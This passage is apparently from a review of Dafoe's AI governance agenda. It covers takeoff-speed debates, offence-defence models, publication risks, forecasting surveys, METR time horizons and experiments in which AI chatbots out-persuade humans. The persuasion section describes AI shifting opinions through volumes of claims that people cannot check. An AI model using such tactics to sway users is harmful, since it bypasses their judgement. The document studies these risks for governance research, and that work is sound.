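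AI Impacts has a weaker reply to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It observes that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world, but concedes that such a loop need not involve a jump as it defines the term. Each step could be only slightly faster than the last, and AI could still soon leave people far behind. A history of jumps is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism that worries Bostrom most, and AI Impacts calls the question open.

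Christiano proposed a test that avoids the word "jump". He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and calls this a slow takeoff. A comment on the forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how quickly this could happen. People produce 100 units a year, and AI output adds to theirs and triples annually. As AI output rises from about 1 unit to 100 over four years, total output rises from 101 to 200, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. The next year, AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles again, to 400.

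When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky also objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come further in the future. Neither was certain, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance, as Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### When general intelligence matters

Dafoe noted that AI progress had so far been gradual and uneven. In 2018 a program could be vastly better than people at one video game and hopeless at another. AI also failed at Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. One example asks whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." If progress stayed uneven, some transformative abilities would probably arrive long before others.

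Many thinkers believed instead that a core faculty of general reasoning might exist. AI that had this faculty only at the level of a four-year-old could combine it with superhuman memory and speed, and learn new subjects quickly. Dafoe thought the idea of artificial general intelligence mattered more for strategy to the extent that three conditions hold:

- The abilities come as a bundle, probably because they all depend on general reasoning.
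- The bundle has transformative effects, such as setting off rapid progress in everything else.
- It arrives early compared with other transformative abilities.

He considered the transformative effects plausible but saw how the other conditions could fail. AI might become superhuman at some kinds of general reasoning while staying below human level at others. AI that excels at surveillance, hacking or circuit design might also be much easier to build than AGI, in which case governments would face radical changes in power before anyone built AGI.

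### Properties to estimate

Dafoe wants to know each ability's strategic properties, meaning how it would change what rivals can do to or with one another. He calls a technology defence-biased if, for a given goal, attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and offence-biased if the reverse is true. A destruction-biased technology makes value easy to destroy but possibly hard to capture. For instance, a hacker who can wreck a power grid may be unable to take it over. First-mover advantages give states or firms a reason to develop or deploy a technology quickly, which adds to the pressure in a race.

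Dafoe asks whether a technology is dual-use, so that outsiders can't easily tell a dangerous military project from a harmless commercial one. He also asks whether it centralises power, favours democracy or dictatorship, or helps people make wiser decisions. The order in which technologies arrive matters too, because the world would be safer if AI that gives good advice came before AI that can deliver a decisive cyberattack.

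Prominent people were already guessing at the answers. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, thought narrow defensive systems would beat general AI because they are specialised. Dafoe replied in a footnote that, by the same logic, narrow offensive systems would also beat general AI. Dafoe's (2019) slides list strategic properties as a project he was pursuing with Garfinkel.

### Offence first, defence later

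In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more, since AI could make it much cheaper to find software flaws or deploy drones. Some scholars had defined the balance as a fixed ratio. If a state has to invest $3 million to defeat a defender who invests $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this definition assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million.

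One of their two main models concerns zero days, which are software vulnerabilities unknown to the developers and users. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends A units of effort and the defender D, and each unit finds one vulnerability at random. The attacker gains a zero day whenever it finds a vulnerability that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds N:

expected zero days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

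Suppose there are ten vulnerabilities, and each side finds one for every unit it spends. If each spends one unit, there is a 90 per cent chance that the defender has missed the vulnerability the attacker finds, so the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. If each spends five, the defender has on average missed half of the attacker's five, which leaves 2.5. If each spends ten, the defender has found all ten and the attacker has no zero days.

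The other model is of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker concentrates at a few points, and needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for at most one unit of each army. If each army has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at each point and the attacker puts one unit at each of two points. The attacker loses 0.4 units at each, so 1.2 units get through.

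| Investment by each side | Expected zero days | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Investment helps the attacker at first, because the defence has gaps, and then helps the defender, who can fill them. Garfinkel and Dafoe give conditions that are jointly sufficient, but not necessary, for this pattern, including that a fully defended point is safe and that the defender can eventually cover every point. Full coverage is probably out of reach in missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and a huge number of them would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets past hits the target, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred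 produce fifty. Defensive drones can hover and coordinate, so they might eventually fill the airspace around a target, although Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain of this.

The zero-day model assumes that developers add no new flaws and that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar tools and find the same flaws, the defender does better. If developers add flaws faster than defenders can find them, the defender may never catch up. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although some users install fixes late. The model is most useful for showing that the same tool can favour either side. Predicting which side will benefit next year would require knowing roughly how many flaws remain, which is hard to estimate.

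It is also unclear how much a shift towards defence helps. Dafoe wrote in the agenda that defence-biased technology broadly makes a world of several powers more stable. The later paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. They do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any war is large. A technology that moved the world only part of the way from offence to defence could therefore leave states worse off.

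In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts that new technology shifts the balance much, partly because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Deaths could stay level, for example, if states fought less often as their weapons became deadlier.

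### Whom publication helps

Researchers affect the balance when they decide what to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software maker before the public.

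In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noted that OpenAI's critics, too, were borrowing ideas from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, argued that publishing such models helps people prepare defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison makes publication look safer than it is. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many misuses of AI to be hard to fix, like the locks, because they exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals who used artificial speech to imitate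 a chief executive on the telephone exploited people's trust in a familiar voice.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Published scientific insights are most useful to experts, code to less skilled users, and trained weights to those who can't afford the training. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reason. They would prefer each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make.

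Defenders can try to detect AI-generated text, but detection has limits. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure how much any publication helped either side, so their conclusion depends mainly on how well their comparisons between fields hold. They also set aside the wider benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

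### Who gains when AI needs less data

Centralisation is just as hard to predict. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) only partly supports the common assumption that large technology companies owe their lead to their data, and that smaller rivals should therefore catch up if AI learns to perform as well with less data.

Tucker and colleagues write a system's performance as f(d), which rises with the amount of data d, but eventually more slowly. Greater efficiency has the same effect as giving everyone more data, either a fixed extra amount, f(d + c), or a multiple of what they already have, f(a × d). Small firms can then reach a level of performance that was once out of their range (the "access effect"), and large firms get better results from the data they have (the "performance effect").

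Large firms may gain more from this. A 5 per cent rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users. Small improvements near perfection can also be very valuable. A system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time completes 999. And if a product such as a self-driving car has to meet a certain standard before it will sell, perhaps only the firms with the most data will reach it.

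The effect on misuse is similarly uncertain. One system needed as few as 32 video frames to make a deepfake, so far more people could use the technique than if it needed thousands of hours of video. But defenders also gain from better tools. Some methods for making AI safe rely on human feedback, which is especially expensive to collect, so they would also become more practical if systems needed less of it.

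Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the levelling effects may still prove stronger. They assume that all firms have the same algorithms and leave out the cost of computing power, so their model can't show which firms would gain in a particular industry.

### AI that helps people cooperate

Dafoe also asked whether AI could help rivals cooperate by mediating disputes, finding deals that benefit strangers, or monitoring an agreement without exposing secrets. Great powers have no strong court to enforce their promises, and he wondered whether contracts adjudicated by AI could partly fill that role.

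He and several AI researchers proposed technical research on these questions in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which they prepared for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wanted to build AI agents that can cooperate, and tools that help groups of people, machines or both cooperate. They organised the work partly around four capabilities: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions.

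Of all the strategic properties, AI's effect on cooperation is the one Dafoe and his colleagues did most to turn from something to predict into something to design. That effect still depends on more than the technology. A system that makes promises credible can also make threats credible, and two companies that cooperate better may use this to fix prices.

### Judging a technology before it exists

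Generals and politicians have misjudged even weapons they already had. Many scholars think the European powers failed to foresee the slaughter of the First World War because they did not recognise how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence. Researchers in 2018, by contrast, had to judge AI systems that nobody had built. There was still demand for answers, because the US National Security Strategy already named AI as critical to the country's future, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*.

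Their own model suggests that "is AI offence-biased?" is too broad a question, because the answer depends on the goal, the two sides, and how much each has invested. Dafoe (2022) also expects the changes from AI to be "broad, deep, and hard to foresee". Researchers have nevertheless continued the work. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, includes the mapping of "strategic parameters" in one of the field's three main lines of research.

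The agenda's list of separate abilities is a poor fit for the general-purpose models of 2026. One model can write software, translate, prove theorems and search code for vulnerabilities, and such models now have little trouble with Winograd schemas. Dafoe was right that abilities would remain uneven, since a model that can prove a new theorem may still misread a simple picture. He also took seriously the possibility that many transformative systems would arrive long before AI had common sense, but much of that common sense came early. Several of the mechanisms he described contributed to this progress, including a shared ability, the stock of text on the internet and a surge of investment. Progress has been rapid and broad but not local in Hanson's sense, because several companies have models of similar ability.

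Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to be ready to judge each strand of AI research on its merits, because a lie detector and a robotic soldier might favour different people. General-purpose models make decisions about publication harder, because a company that releases a model's weights gives attackers and defenders the same wide range of abilities at once.

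## Measuring and forecasting AI progress

The agenda's second topic is how to estimate when AI will gain particular capabilities. A navy, for example, needs to know whether AI might be able to find its missile submarines in five years or in fifty. Dafoe thought that in 2018 experts made predictions only occasionally, nobody measured their accuracy, and experts did not necessarily revise their views afterwards. He wanted researchers to measure the inputs and outputs of AI research and model how the inputs produce the outputs. They could then combine these models with expert judgement in forecasts that anyone could check.

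### Inputs and the compute trend

Dafoe thought the main inputs to AI progress were probably computing power (compute), talent, data, insight and money. He wanted figures for each leading company and country, since a world total doesn't show who is ahead. Researchers especially wanted to understand China's position.

Compute and money are easy to add up. Talent is harder to measure, because a count of researchers gives a beginner the same weight as the inventor of a new method, and insight has no unit. One relatively simple change to an algorithm had hugely improved AI's play of Atari games, and Dafoe thought there might be many more such changes for an AI system to discover.

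Compute also has the longest record, with Kurzweil's data on how much computing a dollar buys going back to 1900 and those of the economist William Nordhaus to 1940. Both show a steady exponential rise. AI Impacts found that the rise had slowed, with computing per dollar doubling about every three to five years, compared with every 1.2 years over the previous quarter-century.

The largest AI projects were growing much faster than that. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported that the total compute used to train leading systems had doubled every 3.5 months for about five years. This works out at about elevenfold growth a year:

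yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 10.8

Cheaper chips could explain only a little of the growth in computing used by the largest AI projects. If computing per dollar doubles every three to five years, a dollar buys about 15 to 26 per cent more each year. If AI chips followed the same price trend, spending on the largest projects had to grow roughly ninefold a year to account for the rest. At that rate, the cost of the largest training run would rise from $1 million to about $60 billion in five years.

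Dafoe was cautious about extrapolating trends in inputs such as compute. He wrote in a footnote that this works best when the underlying dynamics stay the same and researchers can link the input to outcomes that matter. The cost alone made it doubtful that compute could keep growing so fast, and nobody had a good model of what the extra compute would achieve.

### How inputs become progress

Economists use the term "production function" for a formula that gives a factory's output from its labour, machines and materials. Dafoe proposed looking for an "AI production function", which one could write like this:

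progress = f(compute, talent, data, investment, time, earlier achievements)

The hard part is finding f. Researchers would have to learn how far performance rises with more data or longer training, how often a given amount of input produces a breakthrough, and how quickly a newcomer could buy what it lacks. The answers also matter for politics. If spending raises performance quickly, for example, a rich government that starts late can still catch up.

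Dafoe suggested building a model to predict how long AI will take to become superhuman at a task, based on its past performance and trends in inputs. Researchers could then see which kinds of task the model predicted poorly. He thought even a bad model would be worth having, because it would provide "hard evidence of our ignorance".

The implications of the compute trend depend heavily on f. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence might come soon. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a post he revised in February 2019, replied that the same data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain.

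Suppose a system's score on some test rises by 10 points in a year. Someone who believes compute doubles once a year will attribute 10 points to each doubling. If compute actually doubled every three months, the figure Garfinkel used, there were four doublings that year, each worth only 2.5 points. Once money runs short and compute doubles only once a year, the score will rise by 2.5 points a year.

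Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading was more natural. Spending on drug research had grown exponentially while the rate at which new drugs appeared stayed level, and people in that industry saw this as a problem. He thought someone could defend the optimistic reading by estimating how much compute it takes to match the human brain, showing that developers will have that much before growth stalls, and showing that having it is nearly enough. He doubted that anyone could make all these steps convincing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast nevertheless began from estimates of the brain's computing power, and Dafoe later described it as the most rigorous attempt of its kind.

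Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed, and to leave people underwhelmed. He was wrong, but his objection to the inference still holds, because compute was not the only driver of progress. The writer Benjamin Todd names four drivers in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026): initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning (training by reward), giving a model more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Amodei and Hernandez's measure would miss the computing time spent on answers, because it counted only training compute.

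### Choosing what to forecast

In an appendix, Dafoe sets out six criteria for a good forecasting target:

- The target should be relevant, which means that it points to an important economic, security or technical achievement. An example is an ability that would threaten the jobs of a large group of people.
- It should be accurate. Developers should reach it when the important event is near, and not otherwise. A target fails if they can game it, or if it becomes a symbol and attracts effort for its own sake.
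- It should be well specified, so that judges can't later disagree about what the question meant. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's test is whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking for clarification.
- It should be uncertain in the near term. Forecasters learn most from questions with a probability near 50 per cent.
- Success in forecasting it should be a sign of success with long-range questions. Dafoe calls such targets "epistemically temporally fractal", and thinks they are likelier to depend on causes that will still operate in the long run.
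- Each target should add information to the set. If reaching one target guarantees reaching another, the second forecast adds little.

Dafoe states the accuracy criterion in terms of probabilities. E means that the important event has happened or nearly happened, and Y means that developers have reached the target. He wants both P(Y | E), the probability of Y given E, and P(not Y | not E) to be close to 1. The further P(not Y | not E) falls below 1, the more likely the indicator is to give a false alarm when E is not true.

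Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI capable of a decisive cyberattack is near, and that when it is, the indicator appears 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the expected results at two false-alarm rates for 1,000 such situations, including 100 in which the AI is near.

| | 5% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Event near, indicator appears | 90 | 90 |
| Event not near, indicator appears | 45 | 270 |
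| Chance that the event is near if the indicator appears | 67% | 25% |
| Chance that the event is near if it does not appear | 1.2% | 1.6% |

A government that sees a signal from the more reliable indicator has good reason to act. A signal from the less reliable one means there is only a 25 per cent chance that the event is near. Even if that indicator caught every real case, the chance would rise only to 27 per cent. For rare events, forecasters gain much more by cutting false alarms. They have to guess these rates because there are too few past arrivals of transformative AI to measure them.

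Information theory can measure how much forecasters learn from a question. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question carries 1 bit of information if the probability of a yes is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits if it is 10 per cent and 0.08 bits if it is 1 per cent. About twelve independent questions at 1 per cent therefore provide as much information as one at 50 per cent. Dafoe still considers a question well worth asking if one forecaster gives the event a middling chance and the rest of the field is sure it won't happen.

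### Asking the researchers

Dafoe's figures for the chance of radically transformative AI, about 10 per cent within a decade and 25 per cent within two, came from a survey he helped to run, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) answered in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply.

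The main question was when machines, working without human help, would be able to do every task better and at lower cost than people. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability over time, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10 per cent after 9 years and 50 per cent after 45, in about 2061. Respondents differed enormously, and the forecast reached 50 per cent after 30 years among those who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 74 years among those who took it in North America. More senior or more frequently cited researchers did not give noticeably different dates.

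The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than the respondents' region. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the average forecast for occupations reached 10 per cent after 20 years and 50 per cent only after 122 years. Dafoe would have had to write "10 per cent within two decades" if he had used the answers to this question.

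The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year in which the probability would reach 10, 50 or 90 per cent, while others gave the probability for particular years. Both methods describe the same curve, but people who named years gave earlier dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers because nobody knew which was more accurate.

Such gaps suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast to report. A third of them said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when AI would reach this level. Dafoe warned in the agenda that the respondents were not known to be calibrated. A person is calibrated if, for example, events they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. He added that the respondents were not experts in forecasting or in the overall development of AI, although he thought, "informally", that more careful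 approaches gave a similar date.

In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe replaced the agenda's figures with 8 per cent within a decade, 22 per cent within two, and more likely than not by 2060. He took these from a follow-up survey that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They contacted 2,652 conference authors, mostly in autumn 2019, and used 296 of the 524 responses. They also recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them.

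| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50 per cent date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, other wording | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
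| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, the 49 from 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2076 |

Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents to forecast an easier target than in 2016, which should have produced an earlier date, but the date hardly changed. Perhaps people paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about "human-level AI". The 49 repeat respondents moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, though the group is too small to rule out chance.

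Meanwhile, new respondents gave earlier dates than those of 2016 for 13 of 18 specific milestones. The forecast date for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for milestones and their date for human-level AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Dafoe did, to use near-term forecasts to improve long-term ones.

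Zhang and colleagues also made it easier to judge whether a milestone had been reached. Respondents in 2016 estimated when a leading laboratory could reach a milestone within a year if it chose to, while those in 2019 estimated when someone would reach it and make the result public, which outsiders can check. The researchers still found it impossible to choose milestones that were all important, easy to understand and likely to have a clear outcome.

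The choice of statistical method can shift a forecast date by a decade. Grace and colleagues averaged survey respondents' probability curves and estimated that AI would write a bestseller by 2049. Zhang and colleagues used the same answers but took the median of the parameters that define each curve, and got 2059. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to make judgement calls both when they fit curves to the answers and when they combine the curves.

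AI Impacts has repeated the survey with nearly the same questions. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts reported that the expected time to human-level performance had fallen by one to five decades since the previous survey, fourteen months earlier. The questions about tasks and about jobs still got very different answers. A forecast that can move by decades in just over a year is a poor basis for long-term plans, although the change may be good evidence that researchers were surprised.

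### How the forecasts fared

By 2022, Zhang and colleagues could check a few of the milestones. AI had beaten top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents gave it even odds of doing so. In March 2020, a DeepMind program passed the human benchmark on Atari games. The 2016 respondents had forecast this for late 2033, and even people surveyed about six months before the announcement had said 2024. AI had still not beaten the best human players at Angry Birds, though both groups had expected that milestone to come first.

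Together, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022. Two were, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On this early evidence, the respondents were bad at predicting which achievements would come soon, but they were not generally too cautious about AI.

Their forecasts for mathematics look much worse in 2026. In 2016 they expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In the newest survey, from December 2024, over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. It is less clear that AI has reached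 the 2016 survey's milestone for research mathematics, which respondents put 43 years away, because this requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them.

Todd had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Todd's forecast scores (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86. One bad score doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 7 per cent chance sometimes happen, but Todd found that he and many others had made similar mistakes elsewhere.

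| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |

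According to Todd, the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that advances they expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

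Todd attributes his errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also thought of test scores as rising by equal amounts, but if they grow by a constant factor, going from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as going from 10 to 20.

The misses are less damning than they look because they are not independent. A single acceleration raised mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue at the same time, and Dafoe's last criterion was meant to avoid this kind of overlap. The company leaders' better record also doesn't show that they are better forecasters. They could see unreleased systems, but anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well when progress speeds up. Todd's evidence still shows that experts' doubts were no reason to delay preparing for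 advanced AI.

### Time horizons

The "time horizon", a measure from the non-profit evaluator METR, now comes closest to what Dafoe asked for. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) outlines the method. People and AI models attempt the same large set of tasks, and the time people need for a task measures its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A horizon of 20 hours means that the model has even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person 20 hours, not that it can work reliably for that long.

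According to Newsroom America, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months in METR's original plot. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the plot in November and found that models' abilities were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure. Small differences in the doubling time can change a forecast by many months. A model with a horizon of 20 hours is about 6.6 doublings away from a working year of 2,000 hours. Reaching it would take about 27 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and about 37 months if it doubled every 5.5 months.

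Time horizons do well on several of Dafoe's criteria. They put many kinds of task on one scale, and developers' progress gives forecasters something new to predict every few months. Their weak point is accuracy, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Horizons on such tasks might therefore rise quickly while AI remained poor at choosing what to research. METR responded by adding tasks that need more judgement. Its staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and told MIT Technology Review that these weaknesses did not surprise him.

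Forecasters already rely heavily on the measure. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called it the best single piece of evidence, despite its flaws, for predicting when AI will automate programming, meaning when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the trend in the data was faster. He also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Even with a good measure, forecasters have to judge which score would correspond to the event they are predicting.

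Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecast dates again in November, after METR had studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) then forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Because AI now contributes to AI research, trends from the years when people did all the research are a less reliable guide to future progress.

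The inputs have also become harder for outsiders to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Lifland and colleagues had to base their forecast on METR's estimate without being able to check most of the evidence behind it.

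## Studying domestic politics: forms of government, jobs and public opinion

The agenda's second cluster, AI politics, begins with domestic politics. Dafoe asks whether AI will make governments more or less democratic, what people will demand if machines take their jobs, and when public opinion might force a government to act. He says these questions matter to people concerned with extreme risks because domestic changes affect how common democracy will be in the long run and which global institutions are feasible. Such changes could also alter the character of the American and Chinese governments, which he counts among the key actors in AI.

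### Six influences on how a country is governed

Dafoe names six factors that seem especially important to how liberal and democratic a government is: control of wealth, surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advisers and collective action. He mostly refers researchers to the existing literature on inequality and government for the question of wealth. He is concerned that AI may shift power to those with the capital and authority to deploy it.

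People already reveal a lot about themselves through search queries, emails, phone locations and facial recognition cameras. Dafoe thought it plausible that such data would soon be enough to work out a person's behaviour, intentions and social network. Whoever can use this information gains power, so he expected it to first strengthen government authority, and therefore authoritarian rule.

He also hoped that cryptography could soften the usual trade-off between security and privacy. Garfinkel reviewed the relevant techniques for the Oxford group in 2018. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data that stay encrypted throughout. Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Suppose three banks have seen 2, 5 and 1 suspicious payments by the same customer and want to know the total. Each bank splits its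 number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other banks.

| | Part for bank A | Part for bank B | Part for bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A splits 2 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Bank B splits 5 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
| Bank C splits 1 | 6 | 2 | −7 |
| Sum that each bank announces | 9 | 7 | −8 |

The announced sums add up to 8, which is the right total, but no bank can tell how many payments either of the others saw. Police could use more elaborate versions of this technique to look for evidence of a crime without reading everybody's messages. But somebody still has to decide what to look for, and a government could use the same technique to search for dissidents. The cryptography therefore protects citizens only if courts or legislators control the searches.

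A dictator who wants to crush a protest needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out. Dafoe points out that needing the consent of such people has historically constrained leaders, and that autonomous weapons could remove this constraint. The dictator would still depend on the people who build, program and repair the weapons. But there may be far fewer of them than soldiers in an army, and they would not have to face the crowd, so it might be easier to keep them loyal.

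Personal advisers and tools for collective action could instead strengthen citizens. An AI adviser could help people take part in politics with better information and less effort. Dafoe's example of collective action is an American who would vote for a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of the rest of the electorate agreed to do so too. Suppose 45 voters in 100 prefer that candidate, and the two main parties have 30 and 25 supporters. If each of the 45 expects the others to vote for a main party and so does the same, the most popular candidate loses. Software could collect promises to vote for the candidate and make them binding only once enough people had joined.

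Dafoe thought useful personal advisers would probably arrive late, because they seemed to need something close to artificial general intelligence, but they came early. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Besides advising people, these chatbots can try to change their minds.

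### How persuasive AI has become

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Compared with this group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3, even with preparation and cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

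AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a claim was wrong.

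When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The researchers also detected no effect on new donations about four and a half months after the charity experiment. They suggest that AI's influence in practice may depend on how often people talk to it.

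A government that wanted to change minds permanently might therefore need people to keep talking to its chatbots. In an election, though, a shift that lasts a week may be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could gain power by deciding which positions a model will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. These experiments can't show what would happen in a country where the state also silences the other side.

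### From automation to redistribution

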